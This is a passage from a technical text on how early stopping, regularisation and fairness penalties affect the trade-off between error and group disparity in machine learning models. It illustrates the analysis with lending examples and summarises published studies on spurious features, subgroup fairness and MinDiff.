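Regularisation is any technique that keeps a model simpler than the one that best fits the training data. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty (κ/2)w² for each weight, which shrinks the weight to w* × s/(s + κ). Like early stopping, it shrinks slow directions the most. Applied mathematicians were stopping iterative methods early as a form of regularisation in the 1970s, and neural network researchers had adopted the idea by 1989.

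*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient flow stopped at time t with ridge regression with penalty κ = 1/t. It proves that the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights under gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that under ridge, for any stopping time and any features. If the true weights are random and each method uses its best setting, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

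Ali and colleagues showed that stopping at t is equivalent to giving each direction its own ridge penalty, s/(e^(st) − 1), so no single κ reproduces an early stop exactly when directions differ in speed. With the slow proxy at t = 5, the penalty is 0.007 for the merit feature and 0.154 for the proxy. Ridge with κ = 1/5 gives them weights of 0.83 and 0.33, so it shrinks the merit feature more than early stopping does. Neither method uses any information about groups, so they reduce disparity only if the features that carry it happen to be slow.

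According to *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), adding early stopping to ridge regression does not improve predictions on new data if the ridge penalty is already large enough.

The formulas also depend on squared loss. With cross-entropy, if a linear classifier can separate its training cases perfectly, no finite weights minimise the loss, and gradient descent keeps increasing the weights indefinitely. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied this case with more parameters than training cases and noisy labels. They proved that with a well-chosen stopping time the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows, whereas without early stopping they remain wrong by at least a constant amount. This supports, at least for logistic regression,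 the earlier suggestion that a less thoroughly trained model can be better at identifying borderline applicants. But their stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, and they did not study groups.

Wu and colleagues also compared early stopping with ridge for convex, smooth losses such as cross-entropy. The two sets of weights are never more than 45 degrees apart in direction, and their sizes differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. These bounds are loose for a lender who cares about the ratio between two weights. For one data set of two cases, the distance between the early-stopping and ridge paths grows without limit.

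### Adding a fairness penalty

Adding the fairness penalty (λ/2)(0.5w)² to the loss of the slow proxy, where 0.5w is the disparity and λ = 2, makes the proxy weight converge to 1/6 instead of 1, at speed 0.6 instead of 0.1. The final disparity is 0.083. Whether disparity rises or falls during training depends on the starting weight.

| Time | Disparity, starting from zero | Disparity, starting from the fitted model |
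|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.209 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.084 |

If a lender trains a model from zero with the penalty, stopping early leaves less disparity than training to convergence, but the model is less accurate. If the lender instead continues training an accurate existing model with the penalty, stopping early leaves more disparity and less excess loss. Advice to stop earlier for fairness would therefore help only in the first case. The second case is common because many developers start from a pretrained model.

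When there is only one proxy, starting from the fitted model lets one training run with saved checkpoints replace a series of runs with different penalty weights. The merit weight stays at 1 throughout, so the path passes through exactly the models that the lender would get by training to convergence with every λ from 0 to 2. At t = 2, for instance, the proxy weight is 0.418, the value that λ = 0.56 would give.

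This equivalence disappears when several proxies are learned at different speeds. Suppose two proxies have curvatures of 0.1 and 1, and the average of each differs by 0.25 between the groups. The fully trained disparity is again 0.5, and training continues from there with λ = 1. At first the penalty pushes both weights down equally, although a given change in the fast proxy's weight raises the loss ten times as much. At t = 1 the slow weight is 0.89 and the fast one 0.93, for a disparity of 0.453 and an excess loss of 0.0034. The model with the lowest loss at that disparity has weights of 0.83 and 0.98 and an excess loss of 0.0016. A sweep over λ would find this model, because every λ gives the lowest loss for its level of disparity. The training path reaches the sweep's curve only at the end, so stopping at t = 1 gives about twice as much excess loss as necessary.

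### How the favoured group can change

In the two-feature example, applicants from both groups follow the same rule. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) allows the rules to differ. In its model, each group is a Gaussian cloud of cases with its own centre, variance, share of the data and linear rule for assigning labels. A single linear classifier is trained with squared loss on one new case per step. The paper proves that, as the number of features grows, randomness averages out and a few quantities describe the whole run: how closely the classifier aligns with each group's rule, how closely it aligns with the line between the groups' centres, and how large its weights are. The equations for these quantities have an exact solution made of exponentials like the one for w(t).

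The classifier learns fastest along the direction between the groups' centres, because cases vary most along it. In one example, both groups followed the same rule, but a case's position along this direction was enough to classify 90% of cases correctly. With the example's parameters, the classifier learned this direction about 160 times as fast as the others. It first aligned almost perfectly with the line between the groups, then shifted to align with the true rule. Stopping early would have left it relying on group membership as a proxy.

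Jain and colleagues measure bias as the gap in loss between the groups. When the centres coincide and the two rules are similar, the loss at first falls faster for the group with the larger variance, at a rate roughly proportional to each group's standard deviation. At the end of training, if the learning rate is small, the classifier does better on the group with the larger product of population share and standard deviation. Suppose group B makes up a quarter of the data and has twice group A's standard deviation. B's loss falls about twice as fast at first, but the two loss curves cross during training and A ends with the lower loss, because 0.75 × 1 is more than 0.25 × 2.

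When the centres are far apart, training can have three phases. Jain and colleagues give an example in which the majority group has 75% of the cases and the lower variance. The classifier first does better on the majority, whose labels are imbalanced enough that the direction between the centres predicts them well. It then does better on the minority because of the minority's higher variance, and finally on the majority again. Averages over 100 simulations of a two-layer network trained to detect rotated handwritten digits also showed both the single and the double crossing.

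The gap in loss is zero at each crossing, but a crossing is not necessarily a good time to stop. Both groups' losses could still be high, and equal losses do not imply equal approval rates. The crossing also depends on the groups' variances and shares, so a lender whose applicants changed would have to find it again.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, added model size to the analysis. They compared the gap in test error between groups when all groups share one model with the gap when each group has its own model. The shared model amplifies bias if its gap is larger. They derived both gaps for ridge regression on random combinations of the features, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, and used κ = 1/t to convert the ridge penalty into a training time.

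The ratio of the two gaps starts near 1. In their calculations, it then rises above 1 and levels off if there are more parameters than training cases, and falls below 1 and levels off if there are fewer. When the numbers of parameters and cases are close, the ratio first falls and then rises, so there may be a best time to stop training. Both gaps change during training, so a rising ratio does not necessarily mean that the gap a lender cares about is growing.

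Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion from penalty to time is also approximate. Even if the factor of 1.69 held for each group separately, errors of 0.10 and 0.12 under ridge could correspond to 0.15 and 0.12 under early stopping, which would reverse the gap. To check their theory on images, they trained a network on red and green digits after flipping 5% of the red digits' labels and 25% of the green ones'. The shared model had a much smaller gap than the separate models, as they predicted for that case. But both groups followed the same underlying rule, so the experiment did not test the prediction that large models amplify differences between groups with different rules.

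### Shortcuts that suppress other features

Several researchers have studied an extreme kind of proxy, the spurious feature, which is correlated with the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, most landbirds appear in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water, so a classifier can do well by using the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is sex. A classifier that used only sex would label every woman blond and every man not blond, a disparity of 100 percentage points on any of the usual measures.

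*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) analyzes a two-layer network trained with squared loss. Each example is the sum of a core feature that determines the label, a spurious feature and random noise. The two features are at right angles to each other. At the start of training, the network behaves almost like a linear model. Yang and colleagues proved that during this stage each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to time, to the square of the feature's magnitude and to how consistently the feature occurs with one label.

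For example, take 1,000 cases, half with each label, where the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of them. It appears in 475 cases with one label and 25 with the other, a difference of 450, while the core feature appears in all 500 cases of its class. The spurious feature's contribution therefore grows faster if the square of its magnitude is at least 11% larger than the core feature's. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, arrive at essentially the same condition for cross-entropy. The spurious feature comes first if

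spurious strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

where α is the share of cases in which the spurious feature matches the label. With α = 0.95 the factor is 0.9, and with α = 0.6 it is only 0.2.

Fazla and Hashemi prove that, when the condition holds, there is a period at the start of training when the expected loss is below log 2 for cases that fit the spurious pattern and above log 2 for those that do not. Log 2, about 0.69, is the loss of a model that gives everyone a probability of 50%, so during this period the classifier does worse on cases that do not fit the pattern than an untrained one would. The proof assumes very wide networks whose parameters barely move, which makes the mathematics tractable.

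Yang and colleagues also describe the network after the almost linear model has converged. If very few cases break the spurious pattern, the core feature contributes at most about 1.4 times R_s/R_c to the output for cases that fit the pattern, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-magnitude ratios of the spurious and core features. If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the limit is 0.14, on a scale where the correct output is 1. The network already fits most cases, so little training error remains to make it learn the core feature.

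Their method, SPARE, uses this early stage to rebalance the training data. It clusters the training cases by the network's output after one or two epochs, which separates those that fit the spurious pattern from those that do not. It then samples the smaller clusters more often for the rest of training. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst-off combination of hair colour and sex rose from 47.7% to 90.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.1%.

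*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof for a network that keeps learning new features throughout training, which neither of the previous two proofs covers. The proof is for a small problem in which each case has many features, each with a value of +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two features differ and negative if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these two features predicts the label alone. The third feature is a shortcut that agrees with the label in most cases, and the rest are noise. A two-layer network trains on fresh batches of cases with cross-entropy loss, and both layers learn at once. Earlier work had shown that this type of network can learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

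LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each neuron's response to the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output.
- The shortcut then grows exponentially, until the network's decisions depend on it completely. The XOR signal grows at a similar percentage rate but has a much smaller head start.
- For most of the run, the network classifies the majority so confidently that those cases hardly change the weights any more. The growth of the shortcut slows, and the XOR signal almost stops growing.

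They proved that by the time the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the shortcut works and 0% on cases where it fails. The proof assumes that the share of failing cases shrinks towards zero as the number of features increases. In this extreme case, there is no good time to stop, because the early checkpoints already rely on the shortcut and so do all the later ones the theorem covers.

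A network can learn to rely less on a shortcut if a constant share of cases contradicts it. In simulations with 100 features, the shortcut's weight grew too large and then shrank. Several neurons began responding to the XOR signal at around step 500, so stopping before then would have been the worst choice for the minority. When enough cases contradicted the shortcut, the network eventually classified both kinds of case perfectly, although some neurons still responded to the shortcut.

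LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for how long the signal takes to overtake the shortcut in a single idealised neuron. If the signal starts at a strength of 0.01, it takes about 13 units of time (steps times learning rate) when 10% of cases contradict the shortcut, 59 units when 1% do, and 404 when 0.1% do. For a lender with few counterexamples, training longer may therefore be right in principle but take too long. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives a related reason for slow recovery. With losses such as cross-entropy, the gradients shrink as training continues, so removing a spurious component that the model learned early can take exponentially long.

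### What the idealised models leave out

In the lending example, disparity rises with training because the proxy predicts the recorded outcome even when merit is known. In the theories of spurious features, the core feature alone determines the label, so a model that learned it completely would not need the shortcut. This assumption largely explains why longer training can help in those theories. The assumption is doubtful for many lending or hiring records, where base rates differ between groups or past decisions depended on group membership. On such records, more training would teach the model to use the group information better.

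The theories of shortcuts and the theory of Jain and colleagues also describe ordinary training without a fairness penalty. Jain and colleagues, like LaBonte and Muthukumar, assume new cases at every training step, which rules out overfitting, the usual reason for stopping early. A network that sees the same cases hundreds of times can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut without learning the feature that explains them.

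The order of learning also depends on the training algorithm. Most of these proofs assume plain gradient descent, but many developers use Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. In a direction with little curvature, Adam can take much larger steps than gradient descent, so the difference in how quickly features are learned may shrink. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that gradient descent tends to settle on the simplest useful feature, while Adam learns a more varied set of features.

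Step size also affects which features a network relies on, although gradient flow models do not include it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that networks trained with large steps relied less on spurious features. In one experiment with coloured digits, a neuron's use of colour grew and then dropped abruptly after a single large update, presumably because the batch contained digits whose colour did not fit the usual pattern. Two runs on the same data can therefore differ in disparity at the same epoch just because their learning rates differ.

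Before training a linear model, a lender could use the data to calculate how quickly the model will learn each direction. A neural network builds its own features as it trains, and the speed at which it learns them changes, so the lender has to measure error and disparity during training to find out whether the network learns the proxies quickly or slowly.

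## Experiments that record error and disparity at every step

Recording error and disparity at every training step shows whether disparity appears early, late or not at all. The saved checkpoints can also supply part of a trade-off curve, because each one is a usable model.

### From checkpoints to a trade-off curve

To draw a training path, a researcher saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, runs every copy on the same validation cases, and plots each copy's error against its disparity. The researcher then connects the points in training order.

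The table shows two invented runs of the loan classifier. The first is the ordinary run that produced model P, and the second added a fairness penalty and produced model S.

| Run | Epoch | Error | Disparity | On the pooled curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 24% | 6 points | no |
| Ordinary | 20 | 17% | 16 points | yes |
| Ordinary | 100 | 14% | 32 points | yes |
| Penalised | 5 | 26% | 7 points | no |
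| Penalised | 20 | 19% | 9 points | yes |
| Penalised | 100 | 22% | 4 points | yes |

To pool the runs, the researcher sorts all six checkpoints from lowest to highest error and goes through them in order, keeping a checkpoint only if its disparity is lower than that of every checkpoint kept so far. This leaves the lender with four options, whereas the finished models alone would have given two. *FairPOT* (2025) builds its curve with the same filter, using AUC instead of accuracy.

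Stopping time can control the trade-off if a run moves gradually from one end of it to the other and stays close to the pooled curve. Both invented runs do this after epoch 20, but neither produces a model worth keeping before then. After epoch 20, stopping later reduces error and increases disparity in the ordinary run, and does the reverse in the penalised run.

Pooling checkpoints makes early stopping look better than it is, because each added checkpoint is another model that could appear undominated by chance, and because a lender has to choose without the researcher's hindsight.

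Recording error and disparity during training takes little computation. *InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, 2026) describes an add-on that plots gaps between groups in TensorBoard, a widely used program for monitoring training. Computing fairness measures for several groups took 50 to 100 milliseconds per epoch. In one example, a network that detects objects in street scenes scored 85.2% overall, but 94.8% for men in daylight and 59.3% for women at night. The gap was visible by about epoch 20. Chen and Grant suggest abandoning biased runs early to save computation and changing the settings, rather than keeping the checkpoint from epoch 20.

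### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, recorded error and unfairness over thousands of training rounds and pooled the results. They wanted fairness for a very large number of overlapping groups, and their companion theory paper, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), explains why with an example. In a population split evenly by race and sex, a classifier that approves only black men and white women approves half of each race and half of each sex but refuses every black woman.

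They measure the unfairness of a subgroup as

share of all cases that are in the subgroup and have a negative label × |overall false positive rate − subgroup's false positive rate|

Suppose 200 of 2,000 applicants belong to a subgroup and will default. If the classifier wrongly approves 20% of all defaulters but 46% of these 200, the subgroup's unfairness is 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026. Equivalently, the classifier approves 92 of the 200 instead of the 40 expected at the overall rate, and the excess of 52, divided by 2,000, is 0.026. A classifier's unfairness is the unfairness of its worst subgroup, and the tolerance γ (gamma) is the highest unfairness allowed.

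A subgroup is any set of cases picked out by giving each protected attribute a weight and applying a cut-off to the total. There are far too many to check one at a time, so the algorithm searches for the worst one while it trains. Each round has two moves:

1. The learner chooses the classifier with the lowest total of error and penalties, based on the subgroups found so far.
2. The auditor takes an equal mixture of all the classifiers chosen so far and finds the subgroup that violates the tolerance most. This subgroup then counts in the learner's penalties.

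This is called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. Both searches are computationally hard in the worst case, so Kearns and colleagues used a shortcut for both players. It uses linear regression to predict the loss from each possible decision, then picks the decision with the lower predicted loss. With this shortcut, the theory no longer guarantees that the game converges.

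### Four data sets and one pooled curve for each

| Data set | Cases | Prediction | Protected attributes | Error of always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | high violent crime in a community | 18, all about race | 30% |
| Law School | 2,053 | passing the bar exam | 4 | 49% |
| Student | 396 | course performance | 5 | 47% |
| Adult | 2,021 | income of at least $50,000 | 3 | 50% |

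Kearns and colleagues cut the originally much larger Law School and Adult datasets down to roughly equal numbers of positive and negative labels. They ran the game with tolerances from 0 to 0.03, then pooled the error and unfairness from every round of every run. They call the resulting curve "arguably its most important output".

On Communities and Crime, unfairness fell from 0.026 to under 0.005 while error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. The worst subgroup initially had about 52 too many or too few false alarms. That gap fell to fewer than 10, while the classifier made about 80 more mistakes overall. Beyond that point, each further reduction in unfairness added more error. The trade-off curve for Law School was close to a straight line. On Student, eliminating the measured unfairness added only 2 percentage points of error.

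They also ran the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, which constrained one protected attribute at a time. On three of the four data sets, its classifiers were much less fair to subgroups. A few still dominated points on the subgroup algorithm's pooled curve. That could not happen if both algorithms searched perfectly, so even a pool of thousands of iterates can miss better models.

Kearns and colleagues measured all of these results on the training data. They were studying the algorithm's behaviour and left test-set curves for future work. With 18 protected attributes and fewer than 2,000 communities, some subgroups will have unusual false positive rates by chance, and the learner can correct these without becoming fairer to new cases. The fall from 0.026 to under 0.005 may therefore not carry over to new data.

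### Loops, reversals and a border war

The training paths on Communities and Crime were less orderly than the pooled curve. Kearns and colleagues plotted four of them, for tolerances γ = 0.001, 0.005, 0.009 and 0.022. All four started from the unconstrained classifier, with low error and high unfairness. With the three smaller tolerances, error soon jumped as the penalties took effect, and the path made a large loop. On some steps error and unfairness both rose, so stopping inside the loop could easily give a model worse on both counts than one from a few rounds earlier.

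These three paths then entered what the paper calls a "border war", in which the learner reduced error until unfairness exceeded the tolerance, the auditor's penalty brought unfairness back down, and the cycle repeated. The runs finished close to their tolerances, with lower error for larger γ, as the theory predicts. Once a path has settled near its tolerance, γ determines the trade-off and the stopping time has little effect.

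The run with a tolerance of 0.022, only slightly below the unfairness of the unconstrained classifier, followed a different path. Unfairness first fell far below the tolerance, then slowly rose back to it as error declined. During that rise, choosing when to stop would have controlled the trade-off, since later rounds had less error and more unfairness. But this was possible only because the algorithm overshot its target, so a lender could not count on it in another run.

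In a further experiment on the same data, with γ = 0, Kearns and colleagues used only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, so they could check 400 subgroups directly instead of relying on the auditor's shortcut. The first classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often in communities with many white and few black residents. By round 7 the pattern had reversed, and by round 13 it had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 the maximum unfairness across the subgroups had fallen from 0.028 at the start to no more than 0.0028. Stopping at round 7 would have moved the extra false alarms from one set of communities to another.

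Law School runs converged within thousands of rounds, but Adult had not converged after about 180,000. Its error still oscillated over long periods, its unfairness was extremely noisy, and a larger tolerance γ did not reliably produce a lower error. Neither the tolerance nor the stopping time controlled the result. The runs still passed through a wide range of error and unfairness pairs, and the pooled curve included stretches where unfairness fell a lot for little extra error. Kearns and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can be a valuable search tool even when it does not converge. To use it this way, a lender would save many iterates and test them on new data.

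### Single iterates and averaged classifiers

The game's theoretical guarantees apply to the random mixture of all the learner's classifiers, not to the classifier from a single round. Kearns and colleagues proved that one version of the game gets close to the best fair mixture in a manageable number of rounds. The simpler version used in the experiments is guaranteed to do so only in the limit, as the number of rounds grows.

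The latest classifier can have a much larger gap between groups than the mixture of classifiers from all rounds. Suppose the learner alternates between two classifiers. One wrongly approves 30% of defaulters in group A and 10% in group B, and the other does the opposite. An equal mixture of the two wrongly approves 20% in both groups, so its gap is zero. A lender who kept only the latest classifier would have a gap of 20 percentage points, and the favoured group would depend on whether training ended on an odd or an even round.

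Averaging also makes the path smoother. The classifier added in round 1,000 has a weight of one thousandth, so it can change the mixture's error by at most 0.1 percentage points. Late in a run, the mixture is therefore much less sensitive to the exact stopping time than a single classifier is. But the lender must store every past classifier, including the poor ones from the early loop.

Newer constrained methods have a similar problem. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, prove a guarantee for the value of the penalised objective averaged over all steps, and warn that the last iterate is not necessarily the best. But in their experiments, simple gradient steps without averaging could produce models that met the constraints and predicted well.

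### Prescribed acceptance rates

Barthakur and Chamon trained a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants from COMPAS and required it to give every racial group positive predictions at a prescribed rate. A positive prediction means that the defendant will reoffend within two years, as about 46% did. Each group has a multiplier that starts at zero and changes at every step according to how far the group's rate is from the target. The multiplier can be positive or negative, so it can push the group's rate down or up.

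With a target rate of 50%, training converged after about 400 epochs, and the model was as accurate on test data as one that had to satisfy demographic parity but could choose the overall rate. With a target of 90%, training ran for more than ten times as many epochs without meeting the stopping condition, and it produced a classifier that gave everyone the same prediction. If the classifier predicts that everyone will reoffend, it is wrong about 54% of the time.

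The step sizes help to explain the difference. Each epoch was a single step of Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 for the multipliers, so a multiplier could move by at most roughly 0.001 per epoch, or about 0.4 in 400 epochs. A target far from the base rate needs larger multipliers, which take longer to build up, so a stopping time that suits one target can be much too early for another.

Early in such a run, the multipliers are small and the classifier is close to an ordinary one, but the constraints become stronger later. The learning rate for the classifier was 0.2, which is 200 times the rate for the multipliers. If the classifier adjusts quickly enough as the multipliers change, each checkpoint will be close to the model that full training would produce with the current multipliers. Stopping would then be a good control, as in the earlier example of adding a penalty to a fitted model.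 To confirm this, a researcher would have to compare the checkpoints with models trained separately at each penalty weight.

### Fair tabular foundation models

In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, released in August 2026, the penalty weight had a clearer effect than the stopping time. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues pretrained a network on 300,000 artificial tables, treating a randomly chosen column of each table as the protected group. As in the adversarial methods described earlier, a second output learns to predict the group, and the algorithm reverses that output's training signal before it reaches the rest of the network. For comparison, they trained a network with the same design and computing budget but without the fairness components.

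On the ten tasks that Kenfack and colleagues tracked, the fair network with λ = 0.7 ended with almost the same accuracy as the ordinary one and consistently lower disparity. With λ = 25, its accuracy remained lower, but its disparity was by far the smallest. The advantage in fairness appeared early and was especially large late in training. They attribute the slight fluctuations in the curves to measuring error and disparity on real tasks that differ from the training objective.

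The finished models were also tested on all 120 tasks in the benchmark, with these average results:

| λ | Error | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.1% | 7.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 28.9% | 6.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 25 | 31.2% | 5.9 points | 2.5 points |

Raising λ from 10 to 25 added 2.3 points of error and reduced the demographic parity gap by only 0.4 points, but it halved the equal opportunity gap. Because the paths are so far apart, a developer would choose λ first and use the stopping time only for small adjustments.

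Those adjustments may still help. Kenfack and colleagues also plotted several checkpoints for each of four penalty weights, and the best of them offered better trade-offs than the final checkpoints. They note that a developer would need a validation set to select the best checkpoints. The tracked paths are averages over ten tasks, so a checkpoint that looks good on average could be poor for a particular lender. The lender receives a pretrained network and can choose a checkpoint only if the developer releases several.

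### Several trade-offs within one run

Among these experiments, one from medicine comes closest to a single run that offers a choice of trade-offs. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, used reinforcement learning to train models that examine a medical image and write a diagnosis. The model generates several answers to each case and receives a reward for correct ones. Their method divides each group's learning signal by the product of the group's average reward and the square root of its size. This gives more weight to small groups and to groups that the model diagnoses badly. If one group is 100 times as large as another and their average rewards are equal, the smaller group's share of the signal rises from about 1% to 9%.

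They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct. They measured disparity as the largest difference in F1 between groups defined by age and sex, and recorded both every five steps. Disparity was consistently smaller under EQPO than under GRPO, the standard method they started from, and the difference between the two methods grew during training. EQPO also reached a higher F1 score, 0.265 compared with 0.250.

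Dai and colleagues argue that this contradicts the common assumption that fairness must reduce performance. But with F1 scores this low, both models are probably far from the best achievable trade-off curve, which leaves room to improve both performance and fairness. In the final tests, EQPO reduced the F1 gap by 43% for one base model but by only 9% for another.

They then plotted the steps of a single EQPO run by F1 score and F1 gap. Several checkpoints were undominated, and each beat the best GRPO checkpoint on both measures. A hospital could therefore have chosen among different trade-offs without training another model. The stopping time would control the trade-off only if the undominated checkpoints came in a regular order, such as the fairest first. Otherwise the hospital would need to save and compare the checkpoints.

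The experiment's design limits how far a hospital could rely on such a plot. The experiment recorded points every five steps but saved a model only every 20, so most points had no saved model. Some test sets were also small. The chest X-ray set had 225 images for 14 possible findings, and the lung ultrasound set had 96 recordings. Splitting these by age and sex leaves very few cases in some groups, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be noise.

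### Paths that look orderly on only one measure

A fairness measure that changes smoothly during training can hide a reversal in another. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained classifiers on 45,222 people in the Adult dataset, with a limit on the gap between men's and women's average scores. They also trained the classifiers to withstand small, deliberate changes to the inputs. From each run they kept the epoch with the lowest validation loss among those that satisfied the limit. All 30 constrained runs had such an epoch, though they note that this does not prove training had converged.

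The trade-off curve looked orderly as the limit was tightened in five steps. On deliberately altered test inputs, the small neural network's gap in positive decisions fell from 14.8 to 2.9 points. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases, fell from 73.1% to 67.0%.

The equal opportunity gap, however, changed direction. On unaltered inputs and without a limit, the network correctly identified high earners 8.7 points more often among men than among women. At the middle setting, it did so 8.7 points more often among women. Meanwhile, the demographic parity gap fell from 18.3 to 10.0 points. A lender who recorded only demographic parity would have seen a large improvement and missed that the equal opportunity gap was as large as before. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the equal opportunity gap varied by about 5 points between runs.

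Rivas and Frank also prove that a classifier can satisfy demographic parity perfectly and still have an equal opportunity gap of any size. Suppose half of each group would repay, and a lender approves exactly the repaying borrowers in group A and exactly the defaulters in group B. The lender approves 50% of both groups, but the equal opportunity gap is 100 percentage points. A lender who cares about both measures therefore has to record both gaps at every checkpoint, along with which group has the higher rate in each.

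## Experiments with fairness penalties in networks that can memorise

An over-parameterised network has enough parameters to fit every label in its training data, including wrong and unusual ones. Once it fits them all, it makes no training mistakes in any group, so a fairness penalty based on those mistakes has nothing left to reduce. The network can still make many more mistakes in one group than in another on new cases. Stopping training before the network has memorised the labels is one way to keep the penalty effective.

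### How memorising switches off the penalty

Suppose a large network trains on the 200 loans from the first section until it fits every label. It then approves all 60 repaying borrowers in group A and all 30 in group B, so its equal opportunity gap on the training data is zero. The penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so increasing λ has no effect. The ordinary loss is also close to zero, so the network hardly changes with further training. Among new applicants, it might still approve 90% of the repaying borrowers in A and 70% of those in B.

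The gap on new cases persists partly because a network can memorise a few exceptions instead of learning a pattern that covers them. In the CelebA celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained an ordinary network to convergence on these images in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every combination of sex and hair colour, but only 41.1% of the test images in the combination where it did worst.

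A demographic parity penalty does not vanish in this way unless the groups' base rates are equal. A network that has memorised the 200 loans still has a gap of 30 points between the groups, like the perfect classifier in the first section. The penalty can still fail on new data, because a network that can memorise may close the training gap by changing its decisions on particular people in the training set, without changing how it treats anyone else.

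### MinDiff on photographs of birds and celebrities

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested MinDiff, the main fairness penalty in the responsible AI toolkit of the neural network library TensorFlow. MinDiff targets equal opportunity by taking the people whose true label is positive and comparing the whole distribution of their scores in one group with that in the other. This avoids the weakness, described earlier, of comparing only average scores. But if the network gives every positive training case a score of 1, the two distributions are identical and the penalty is zero.

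They varied the size of the network on two data sets. For Waterbirds, where the background of the photograph serves as the group, they used a fixed pretrained network to convert each of the 4,795 training images into numerical features. They then applied a random transformation to produce between 10 and 10,000 new features, and trained only a logistic regression on these. The classifier could fit every training label with about 400 features. For CelebA, they trained a whole 18-layer network to recognise blond hair, with men and women as the groups. They varied the network's width (the number of channels in its first block) from 1 to 64, and it could fit every training label at widths of about 11 or more.

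Veldanda and colleagues recorded the fairness gap on the CelebA training data during runs of 48,000 steps with λ = 1.5. The gap was small at first, because an untrained network's guesses are equally bad for every group. In the over-parameterised network, the ordinary loss and the gap both reached zero at around step 20,000, and learning stopped. They call this an "illusion of fairness". In a smaller network, the gap stayed above zero throughout, so the penalty continued to affect training.

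The test results below are averages over ten runs. The false-negative gap is the difference between the shares of blond men and blond women that the network fails to recognise as blond. It is the same size as the equal opportunity gap.

| Width | λ | Test error | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4.74% | 48.8 points |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5.47% | 37.1 points |
| 64 | 0 | 4.99% | 42.5 points |
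| 64 | 1.5 | 5.40% | 41.6 points |

At width 5, the penalty reduced the gap by almost 12 points. At width 64, it reduced the gap by only 1 point, well within the uncertainty of 2 to 3 points on each figure, and still added 0.4 points of error. Similarly, on Waterbirds, the penalty lowered the gap substantially in small models but had no visible effect on the gap or the error in large ones.

### Stopping, flooding and weight decay

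A gap of 40 points would be unacceptable for most purposes, so Veldanda and colleagues also gave each group its own cut-off, chosen on validation data to minimise errors while keeping the gap to 10 points or less. They then compared the test errors of networks trained in different ways. Holding the gap constant shows whether a training method reaches a better trade-off curve or only a different point on the same one.

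They tried three main ways to stop the network from memorising its labels:

- **Early stopping** ended training once the validation loss had risen for a set time. One version watched the ordinary loss, and another watched the total loss, which includes the MinDiff penalty.
- **Weight decay** penalised large parameters, as ridge regression does.
- **Flooding** kept the ordinary loss from falling below a chosen level b.

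Flooding replaces the ordinary loss L with |L − b| + b. With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.3 is unchanged, but a loss of 0.07 becomes 0.13, and gradient descent pushes L back up. The training loss therefore stays near 0.1, roughly the loss of a network that assigns 90% probability to every correct label. Because the network never fits the labels perfectly, the groups' scores can still differ, and MinDiff can keep reducing the difference.

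These are the CelebA test errors after the cut-off adjustment, with λ = 1.5 wherever there is a penalty:

| Training method | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, full training | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff, full training | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff, stopped on ordinary loss | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff, stopped on total loss | 8.65% | 7.38% | 6.80% |
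| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

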